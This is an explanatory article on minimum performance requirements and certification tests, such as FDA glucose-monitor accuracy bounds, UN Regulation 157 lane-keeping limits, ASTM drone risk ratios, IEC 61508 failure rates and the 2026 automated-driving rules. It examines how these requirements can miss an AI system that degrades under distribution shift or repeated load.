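# Minimum performance requirements and certification tests for AI systems that degrade

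## What is a minimum performance requirement?

A minimum performance requirement sets the level of measured performance a product must reach and the conditions under which it must do so. Regulators write such requirements for cars, aircraft and medical devices, and pair them with certification tests. These are defined procedures whose results an authority or independent assessor accepts as evidence that the product meets the requirement. This is harder to do for artificial intelligence (AI), partly because an AI system's performance can fall after the test, when its inputs change or when people use it for a long time or repeatedly.

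The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written an unusually complete requirement for continuous glucose monitors, the sensors that many people with diabetes wear. Some monitors send their readings to automated insulin pumps, so a false reading can lead to a wrong dose. One clause of FDA's order *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers readings in the low range, below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The maker compares each of these readings with a laboratory measurement of blood from the same moment and calculates the share that are within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed 85%. The clause and the order around it have five parts.

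| Part | What it settles | For the glucose monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | What the tester measures | Share of readings under 70 mg/dL that lie within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value |
| Threshold | How good the result must be | Above 85% |
| Operating envelope | The inputs, users, environment and duration for which the claim holds | Adults, low glucose, the whole period of wear |
| Required confidence | How sure the tester must be | The 95% bound must clear the threshold, as well as the observed share |
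| Consequence of failing | What follows from a miss | The device falls into class III and needs premarket approval |

A confidence bound is a limit that a tester computes from the data using a method that is right a stated proportion of the time, here 95 times in 100. A maker with 86 good readings out of 100 independent ones would fail because the bound would be about 79%.

FDA set several limits, which are stricter for larger errors. For readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, the lower bound on the share within 15% of the laboratory value must exceed 70%, and the lower bound on the share within 40% must exceed 99%. When the monitor shows a value under 70, the laboratory value may never be above 180, because such an error could lead the patient to take the opposite of the treatment they need.

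The 85% clause covers all low readings together, so a sensor can meet it even if its performance falls below 85% late in its life. For example, a ten-day sensor might be within the band for 98% of low readings in its first seven days and 78% in its last three. If the readings are spread evenly, the overall share is 92%, and with enough data the sensor passes. FDA separately requires consistent performance throughout the wear period, but doesn't set a number for "consistent". It also requires makers to prevent people from using a disposable sensor past its claimed life, so the device itself enforces that limit.

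### Performance standards and process standards

The glucose requirement is a performance standard because it specifies what the device must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. A process standard specifies how people must develop the product. DO-178C, the December 2011 guidelines that developers follow to get aircraft software approved, is mostly a process standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists DO-178C's subjects as planning, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The objectives depend on the software's level, which depends on how bad a failure would be. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes five categories of failure, the most severe of which is "catastrophic".

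*Introduction to DO-178C*, by the software verification company Rapita Systems, gives the usual reason for regulating the development process even though passengers care about the result. Engineers can calculate how often a mechanical system will fail from the known failure rates of its components, but software fails because of design errors, and nobody has an agreed way to calculate a rate for those.

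This arrangement has a logical gap, which *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) calls a conundrum. Aviation authorities tolerate catastrophic failures at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours, and the next most serious category at about one in ten million. The software objectives, however, all concern correctness, and more critical software has to meet more of them. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, set 65 objectives for the second-highest level and 66 for the highest, and one more objective can hardly explain a hundredfold drop in the failure rate.

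Rushby's solution, which builds on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others, is to treat the evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. The probability of failure is therefore the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that imperfect software fails. This fixes the logic, but someone still has to estimate the probability of perfection by judgement.

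Still, Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. This was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. He gave much of the credit for the earlier record to factors outside the guidelines, such as thorough accident investigation, experienced suppliers and aircraft generations 10 or 20 years apart. AI developers replace their models within months and have no comparable history of investigated accidents, so a process standard for AI would have much less support from such factors. Some regulators ask instead for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

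### Who certifies, and against what test

Under type approval, an authority verifies that a product complies before anyone may sell it. The European Union does this for road vehicles, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The United States relies on self-certification, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) certifies no vehicles. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) states that the manufacturer must certify its own product with "reasonable care" and faces civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. The agency typically checks afterwards by buying new vehicles and testing them.

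In independent conformity assessment, a body that is neither the maker nor the government checks whether a product meets the requirement. Many medical devices in Europe go through such bodies. In practice, the different kinds of assessment overlap. In the United States, engineers who are employed by aircraft companies but approved by the FAA do much of the oversight of aircraft software. Rushby acknowledged that this looks like a conflict of interest, and noted the counterargument that insiders know their system better than outsiders do.

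A performance requirement is separate from the test used to check it, whoever does the certifying. NHTSA's test for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel through a precise manoeuvre, so it cannot be run on a car without a steering wheel. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a maker could not validly certify a vehicle on which the agency could not run its tests. It withdrew that view in December 2020, writing that test procedures "are not performance requirements themselves" and that a maker may rely on simulation or engineering analysis if it takes reasonable care to establish that the vehicle meets the standard (NHTSA, 2020).

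The US rule on automatic emergency braking has the same two layers. From September 2029, unless NHTSA changes the rule, most new light vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. NHTSA has already corrected an error in the test scenario with an obstructed pedestrian, in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

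US law also requires vehicle standards to be objective. In 1972, a federal court interpreted this to mean that compliance must be determined by instrument readings, not by anyone's opinion. Tests of AI often aren't objective in this sense. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that rankings of AI agents (systems that plan and take actions with software tools) change with the sample of tasks, the running time and the choice of judge. If a different judge would have failed the same system, a pass is little evidence that the system meets the requirement.

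### Degradation when inputs change

Degradation is a fall in measured performance relative to performance under the reference test conditions. It can happen to a system that nobody has altered, because the inputs or the correct answers in use differ from those in the test. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, or label, such as "pedestrian". p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each label is for a given input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three forms of distribution shift.

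In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. One example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Pedestrians look darker, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". A deteriorating camera mount has a similar effect because the camera vibrates more, so mechanical wear changes the software's input.

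In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Suppose a screening model catches 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Half of its alarms are correct in a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, but only about 8% are correct where 1% are sick, even though the model still catches 90% of the sick. Whether it has degraded depends on which metric the requirement uses. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a class that the model never learned as label shift. This is worse because the model cannot give a correct answer for that class.

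Concept shift changes p(y|x) but not p(x). If doctors lower the cut-off for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, a patient at 135 has the same reading as before, but the correct diagnosis is now high blood pressure. A monitor that checks only the inputs would not detect this change.

A shift can occur within a system's operating envelope, which for vehicles is called the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A mistake on a Chinese sign does not count against the detector, because the sign is outside its domain. But a rare European sign is within the domain, so a mistake on it counts fully, even if the training images included hardly any such signs. A test set with the same gap as the training images would miss the problem.

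### Degradation under repeated load

Repeated load means many instructions, turns, steps, sessions or attempts on the same system. Each cycle of load can leave a little damage in metal, but a model with frozen weights accumulates none because its learned parameters no longer change. Other parts of the system do change, and which ones change depends on the form of the load.

Within a session, a language model works from its context, the text of the conversation so far. Each turn makes the context longer and carries earlier mistakes forward. This is also distribution shift, but the user and the system produce it together. Unlike a crack in a wing spar, the shift goes away when a new session starts.

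Memory can carry degradation from one session to the next. Some agents keep notes, task lists, permissions and credentials between jobs, and Pan and colleagues list reusing stale entries as one way such agents fail. Tools and documents also change between sessions. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no single component appears to have failed. Systems that update their own weights from experience are the exception to the frozen-weights rule. Pan and colleagues would treat each such update as a repair, after which the system has to qualify again.

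The chance that every attempt succeeds can fall as the number of attempts grows, even if the system does not degrade. A system that succeeds on 90% of runs might have a 90% chance of success on every task. If its runs are independent, ten runs of the same task will all succeed only 35% of the time. Another system with the same average accuracy might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth, so all ten runs would succeed on 90% of the tasks. A user who needs the same job done correctly every day would find these two systems very different.

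### Why average accuracy is not a reliability claim

Developers usually report AI performance as average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Pan and colleagues regard that figure as a measure of capability. They say a claim of reliability rests on a definition of failure, an operating envelope, and evidence, which together they call the reliability triangle. The glucose requirement has all three parts. Its metric and threshold define failure, its operating envelope is the same as the triangle's, and its clinical data, with their confidence bound, are the evidence. The triangle leaves out only the consequence of failing, which is for an authority to add.

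Besides wrong answers, their definition of failure covers unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and unsafe use of tools, even when the system completes its task. On their view, a system behaves reliably if it recognises a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a person. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This is difficult to test because, as they concede, the reasoning that a language model writes out may be an explanation made up afterwards. An assessor can check from a log whether an agent used a forbidden tool, but judging whether the written steps produced the answer is much closer to the kind of opinion that vehicle law is meant to exclude.

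The envelope matters because a good score in one setting doesn't show that a system will perform well in another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a model that detected diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs with high sensitivity and specificity. This result supports the claim that the model can detect the disease in such photographs. The claim that it can guide referrals in a particular clinic needs a separate study, because image quality and patients differ across settings. The paper adds that when one dataset is split at random into training and test halves, both can contain the same quirk, and a model can score well by exploiting it.

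Finally, failure counts need a denominator, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 "disengagements", occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements would give a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. The definition of failure also limits the claim, because a company could have few disengagements and still learn little about how often its cars would crash.

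Pan and colleagues hold that such evidence remains valid only while the conditions behind it are materially unchanged, so a new prompt, tool or model version requires retesting the affected parts. Without a record of the configuration that produced a benchmark score, an assessor cannot tell whether the score still applies.

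## What numerical limits do existing standards set?

FDA's clause for glucose monitors requires a minimum share of readings to be accurate. Other standards set limits on a physical distance, risk relative to a baseline, performance relative to a simulated human, or the failure rate. Each of these limits leaves something unmeasured, so an AI system could get worse in that respect and still comply.

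### Distances and times

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle within its lane for long periods without driver input. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements the system must meet before an authority can approve the vehicle. The driver may switch it on only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covered passenger cars up to 60 km/h. The 2023 text raises the limit to 130 km/h and includes heavier vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes an adopted supplement on lane changes and terminology, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists another under consideration.

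The simplest limit in the regulation is the minimum distance to the vehicle in front. It equals the following vehicle's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap, which grows with speed. These are the values for cars and vans.

| Speed (km/h) | Minimum time gap (s) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
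| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 |

Buses and lorries must keep a following distance of at least 2.4 seconds, or 40 m, at 60 km/h. Above that speed the regulation sets no figures, and each country's law applies.

At 60 km/h, this distance of 26.7 m gives the system roughly 1.4 seconds to detect the danger and start braking. This assumes that both vehicles are travelling at that speed, and that the one in front brakes at 7 m/s² and the automated one at 6 m/s², the maximum rates in one of the regulation's annexes. The front vehicle stops in 19.8 m and the automated one needs 23.1 m once it is braking, which leaves about 23.4 m to travel before braking starts. A system whose reaction time had risen to 1.6 seconds would crash even though it had kept the prescribed distance. For this reason, the regulation also has a separate clause requiring the system to avoid a collision when the vehicle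 in front brakes as hard as it can.

The distance rule has an exception for disruptions. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system may restore it "at the next available opportunity" without harsh braking. The rule sets no time limit for this, so a system could take longer and longer to restore the gap without clearly breaking the rule.

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 sets a limit for the cut-in itself. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The system must avoid a crash whenever

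time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. Both terms have a physical interpretation. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose a closing speed of v, and dividing that distance by v gives the first term. The other 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before full braking.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the first term is 10/12, or 0.83 seconds, so the limit is 1.18 seconds. The gap is then 11.8 m, of which the car uses 3.5 m during the delay and 8.3 m while braking. At 20 m/s the limit is 2.02 seconds and the gap is about 40 m, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed.

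The tester measures the gap when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The clause applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the gap at 10 m/s is 11 m, the clause does not require the system to avoid the crash, but the system must not switch itself off.

The clause doesn't set a minimum success rate. If a system failed at random to recognise one cutting-in vehicle in a thousand, twenty track tests would have only a 2% chance of revealing the fault. Even if the failure rate rose to one in a hundred, the system would still pass all twenty tests 82% of the time.

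Some numerical limits also did not rise with the maximum operating speed. The 2021 text required the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian at any speed it could operate at, up to 60 km/h. When the United Nations raised the maximum operating speed to 130 km/h, it kept the 60 km/h limit for this test. Above 60 km/h, the system only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision", and the regulation sets no numerical minimum for that reduction.

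Sensor range has a minimum at every speed. The maker must declare how far ahead the vehicle can reliably recognise a target, and this distance must be at least 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. The figures assume braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 m, which leaves about 20 m, or just over half a second at full speed. At 60 km/h the spare distance is 18 m, or 1.1 seconds.

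The regulation also addresses degradation directly by requiring the declared range to account for how components deteriorate with time and use. The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the range below the minimum during the system's life. The vehicle must also check itself, for example by confirming after each start that it has detected an object at least as far away as the declared range. These provisions suit problems such as a lens clouding over or a radar drifting out of alignment. They wouldn't necessarily catch a recognition model that still detects cars at 150 m but has trouble with a new type of vehicle.

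### Risk compared with a baseline

Drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight generally need a detect-and-avoid system, which senses other aircraft and moves the drone out of their way. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) limits the danger that remains when a drone has the system to a fraction of the danger without it. The standard covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. For high-risk airspace, it refers to standards such as DO-365C, from the aviation standards body RTCA.

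ASTM defines two dangerous events. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A loss of well clear is a less serious breach of a larger zone, which for these drones extends 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. The risk ratio for each event is its probability in an encounter when the drone has the system, divided by its probability when the drone does not. A ratio of 1 means the system has no effect, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every such event.

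Engineers mostly estimate the ratio by simulation, because nobody could safely stage thousands of near collisions. They create encounters with realistic speeds, climb rates and angles of approach, and run each one twice, once with the drone holding its course and once with the system able to change it. If 10,000 encounters lead to 500 near mid-air collisions without the system and 90 with it, the risk ratio is 90/500, or 0.18. ASTM requires a statistically significant number of encounters that represent the intended airspace, and a sample of physical test data to validate the simulation.

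The limits in the 2023 edition, F3442/F3442M-23, depend on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out. ASTM has since issued a new edition, F3442-25.

| Other aircraft | Near mid-air collision | Loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out | 0.18 or less | 0.40 or less |
| Has only a transponder, or sends no signal | 0.30 or less | 0.50 or less |

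The 2020 edition had the same four numbers, but its table put aircraft with only a transponder in the stricter row. ASTM moved them to the other row in 2023, which raised the limit on near collisions with these aircraft from 0.18 to 0.30.

A risk ratio also depends on the mix of encounters. A system might prevent 95% of near collisions when aircraft meet head-on but only 60% when one overtakes the other. If 70% of the near collisions that would happen without the system are head-on, the overall ratio is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.155, and the system passes the stricter limit. With an even split, the same system has a ratio of 0.225 and fails.

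The ratio also does not limit the number of near collisions. If crewed traffic doubles, the drone will have roughly twice as many encounters and twice as many near collisions at the same ratio. ASTM notes that the ratio is uninformative where encounters are extremely rare, because the denominator is close to zero. The ratio also does not distinguish near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it caused. In the example above, the drone could have caused some of the 90 near collisions by turning into the path of an aircraft that would otherwise have missed it.

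The biggest omission is equipment failure. ASTM's ratios cover a system working normally, including its usual delays and limited field of view, but exclude broken sensors, lost radio links, corrupted logic and pilots who do not respond. If a system with a ratio of 0.18 were out of action during a tenth of its encounters, its true ratio would be 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.26. ASTM limits such failures separately, as a rate per flight hour.

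### How good is the human baseline?

The case for a risk ratio of 0.30 is based partly on how well human pilots avoid each other. US rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, so a drone that does this at least as well as pilots do should not make the airspace more dangerous. The FAA funded flight tests to measure how well pilots do it. ASSURE's *A65* (2024), a report by a university research alliance, describes the tests and the simulations that followed.

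The researchers recruited student pilots at Delta State University in Mississippi. Each student wore eye-tracking glasses and flew a light aircraft, usually a Cessna 172. Another aircraft approached, crossed their path or flew below them as they overtook it. This "intruder" was a light aircraft, a helicopter or a 60% scale model of a Piper Cub. The students did not learn the true purpose of the flight until afterwards. When a student reported seeing the other aircraft, a researcher on board recorded the time. A safety pilot with a traffic display sat in the right-hand seat, and the planned flight paths kept the two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically.

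The tests covered 137 pilots, including those from an earlier project. The researchers used the sightings to fit a model of how likely a pilot is to spot an aircraft, given its apparent size and distance, the visibility and the pilot's attentiveness. They then simulated thousands of encounters in which one or both pilots looked out and turned away after spotting the other aircraft. ASSURE found that for most values of attentiveness, the resulting risk ratios were in line with ASTM's limits for aircraft that send no signal, which are 0.30 for near mid-air collisions and 0.50 for loss of well clear. The October 2025 version of the report was still awaiting FAA review.

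This suggests that ASTM's limits are close to current human performance, at least for pilots like these. But the students may be a weak baseline. Eye tracking showed that less experienced pilots often searched a narrow range of angles, while more experienced ones scanned much more of the view from the cockpit. If more experienced pilots also spot more aircraft, a drone that matches the students could be worse than an average pilot. On the other hand, the students flew in weather good enough for visual flight and typically met the same intruder several times in about an hour, which may have made them more alert than usual.

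The agreement also depends on the attentiveness value, which varies between people and flights. Even a perfect match would show only that drones are as safe as pilots are now, in current traffic. ASSURE cautions that the simulations may need updating as more drones enter the airspace and encounters become more frequent.

### A simulated driver as the pass mark

UN Regulation 157 uses human performance differently. Besides its distance limits, it has a general rule that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver for deciding which collisions are preventable. An assessor can put one of these models in the same situation as the automated vehicle. If the model avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the automated system should have avoided it too. If the model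 crashes, the annex classes the situation as unpreventable.

The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Both models simulate only braking, so neither can show whether a good driver would have steered around the danger.

The first model uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, the modelled driver begins to perceive a risk when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, 0.75 seconds to begin braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, but brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before braking starts and by about 9.5 m more before the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the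 other car crosses the 0.375 m threshold.

The second model brakes in anticipation of a collision, in proportion to the risk. It first checks whether the other vehicle is on course to enter the path of the model's own vehicle before that vehicle can get past. If so, it compares the gap with two distances, a safe distance that allows comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and an unsafe distance that requires maximum braking at 6 m/s². The model expresses the risk as a number between 0 and 1, and a proactive risk of 0.5 leads to braking at 2 m/s², half the comfortable rate. If a second measure shows the situation is critical, the braking rises from 4 towards 6 m/s².

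The two models can behave very differently in the same situation. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at 24 km/h starts moving into its lane, so the closing speed is again 10 m/s. The formulas in the United Nations annex imply that the second model starts braking gently at a gap of about 48 m. The first model does nothing until the gap is below 20 m.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. In each case, another car had cut in sharply and the driver had braked in time. They reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with a constant speed. They then let each model take over and recorded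 when it braked and whether it crashed.

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The results for the two models were as follows.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Timing compared with the real driver | Later in 79% of these events | Earlier in 74% |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
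| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The first model waits 1.15 seconds however urgent the situation is. In that time, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 m sideways, but one swerving at 2 m/s moves 2.3 m and is largely in the lane by the time the model starts braking. Olleja and colleagues concluded that this model does not represent a competent and careful driver. The second model sometimes braked too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it reacted to a car still two lanes away.

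The choice of model determines which crashes count against a system. An ordinary driver avoided a crash in all three events where the first model crashed. If an automated vehicle had also crashed in those events, an assessor using the first model could have called the result unpreventable. The second model avoided all three crashes, so an assessor using it would have failed the same vehicle. The regulation permits guidance from either model. Olleja and colleagues point out that the second model could also make the pass mark too strict. If it brakes at a slight wobble that a careful human would ignore, it may avoid a crash from a sudden swerve a second or two later that the human could not avoid.

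The sample is small, so although three crashes in 24 dangerous events is 12.5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%. The sample also consists almost by definition of drivers who avoided a crash, because the researchers excluded crashes and events to which distraction contributed. They argue that this made little difference, because only 3 of the 685 initial events were crashes. They also think the drivers were probably no better than average, partly because 66% were under 35, compared with 32% of US licence holders. If so, a model of a careful driver should brake earlier than these drivers did, and the first model looks even worse. Still, 38 American near-crashes cannot establish exactly when a careful European driver would brake.

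Even a well-validated model would set no limit on how often dangerous situations arise. It evaluates each situation separately, so an automated car that gets into danger more often as its performance degrades would face the same test each time.

### Trial endpoints

Medical regulators often rely on a statistical endpoint, a result that the maker commits to before a clinical trial begins. An early AI example was IDx-DR, which uses photographs of the retina to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a doctor interpreting the images. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published its pivotal trial, the main evidence for the FDA's authorisation, in 2018.

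The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with the eye disease, at ten primary-care sites in the United States. Specialists at an independent reading centre judged separate, more detailed images of the same eyes, and their judgement served as the correct answer. The researchers had set goals of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The observed sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%.

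The 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 88.3% to 92.7%, well above the goal. For sensitivity it ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below 85%. The sensitivity result would have failed FDA's requirement for glucose monitors, under which the lower confidence bound must exceed the threshold. Two standards with the same 85% threshold can therefore require quite different amounts of evidence.

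The sensitivity and specificity also describe only the patients for whom the system gave an answer. It did so for 96.1% of those whose reference images were good enough to judge. This third figure matters because a system could improve its apparent accuracy by rejecting more of the difficult photographs. The trial measured performance over one period, with one type of camera and trained operators. It could not show whether sensitivity would fall after several years, when clinics might have different staff, patients and equipment.

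### Failure rates

A failure-rate limit caps how often something may go wrong per hour or per use. ASTM's drone specification sets modest limits for detect-and-avoid systems, which must have fewer than one loss of function per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and fewer than one per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace. The limits are ten times stricter for "hazardously misleading information", when an undetected fault makes the system give wrong guidance that leads to a dangerous manoeuvre. A pilot can land or take other precautions only if they know that the system has failed.

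ASTM derived the factor of ten from FAA guidance for small aircraft. In that guidance, a misleading failure usually ranks one severity category above a simple loss, and each category changes the permitted rate tenfold. The 2020 edition set limits of one misleading failure per 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and the 2023 edition relaxed both by a factor of ten.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission, groups failure rates into four safety integrity levels. It sets different limits for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shut-off valve, and equipment that works continuously.

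| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

For equipment that rarely acts, the level depends on how often technicians test it, because a fault can stay hidden until the next test. Suppose a valve develops such faults at random about once in 100,000 hours. If technicians test it once a year, a fault will have existed for half a year on average when they find it. The average chance that the valve is broken when needed is then about (8,760 hours ÷ 2) ÷ 100,000 hours, or 4.4%, which is level 1. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%, which is level 2.

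This calculation works for random hardware faults, which appear at some point and which a technician can find and repair. Software faults have usually been there from the start, so IEC 61508 deals with them mainly by prescribing development methods for each level, much as DO-178C does for aircraft. A blind spot in a trained model with frozen weights is also there from the start, and running the same test images every month would give the same result and reveal nothing new about it. A certified level might then reflect the computer's reliability and the developers' care, without any measurement of how often the model is dangerously wrong.

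Aviation limits each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. When European and American authorities developed the rule, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New aircraft were to do no worse, so all their systems together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion hours. That rate is far too low to observe in ordinary test flights.

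The arithmetic depends on engineers being able to list about 100 conditions and add up their risks, which is harder with AI. If one vision model supplied the information for landing, taxiing and avoiding other aircraft, a single weakness such as poor recognition in fog could cause failures in all three at once. The limit is also an average per flight hour, so a system could be ten times more likely to fail in the last hour of a ten-hour flight than in any earlier hour and still meet it, provided the earlier hours were safe enough.

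## Why do newer rules for AI contain so few pass marks?

UN Regulation 157 can use formulas for cut-ins and following distances because a lane-keeping system on a motorway meets only a few kinds of situation. A driverless taxi in a city meets many more, and the newest international rules for such vehicles set hardly any numbers. They require the maker to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Most of the numbers are now in the maker's own documents, and an assessor has to judge whether they are good enough.

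The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted these rules in June 2026 in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries where makers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support them.

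Neither version automatically changes national law everywhere. Each country decides whether to adopt GTR 26. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

### How a safety case replaces a test

The driving requirements in GTR 26 are qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this rule is stricter than any pass mark, but no finite number of tests could show that a vehicle will never cause a collision. In practice, the maker has to show in a safety case that the vehicle is free from "unreasonable risk".

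In a safety case, a maker splits a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose a robotaxi maker claims that its taxi will cause at most one death in 10 million hours of driving. It allots a tenth of that risk to collisions with cyclists who cross the road, which allows one such death in 100 million hours. If the taxi meets a cyclist on a collision course once every five hours, and one collision in 20 is fatal, the taxi must avoid the cyclist in all but one in a million encounters. The maker then needs simulations to estimate the failure rate, track tests to show that the simulations are realistic, and road data to show how often the taxi meets cyclists.

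An assessor can challenge any of these steps. In a university town, the taxi might meet ten times as many cyclists, and the permitted failure rate would drop to one in 10 million. If the simulations were based on new cameras, the maker would need more evidence about scratched or ageing ones. This safety case does contain a pass mark, but the maker chose it, and a competitor could arrive at a different one from equally plausible assumptions.

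GTR 26 also requires a safety management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to find and handle risks throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors from inside and outside the company must check it periodically. They might find that nobody investigates reports of near misses, for example, but an audit doesn't measure how often the vehicle hits cyclists. Rushby found the same problem in the guidelines for aircraft software, where following good practice doesn't establish a failure rate.

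The drafters deliberately included few pass marks. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

### Which driver is competent and careful?

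The closest thing to a threshold in the new rules is a comparison with people. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires an automated driving system to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

Regulation 157 uses the same phrase and provides two computer models of such a driver, which give different results for some crashes. The newer rules leave the method open. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises proposed explanatory text that treats the driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". The maker explains how it determines and applies the concept, taking national differences into account. It can use a reference driver, an approach based on behaviour or a combination, and the text does not presume that any of these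 is better. The United Kingdom had proposed a similar clarification on 31 May 2026, according to the same document.

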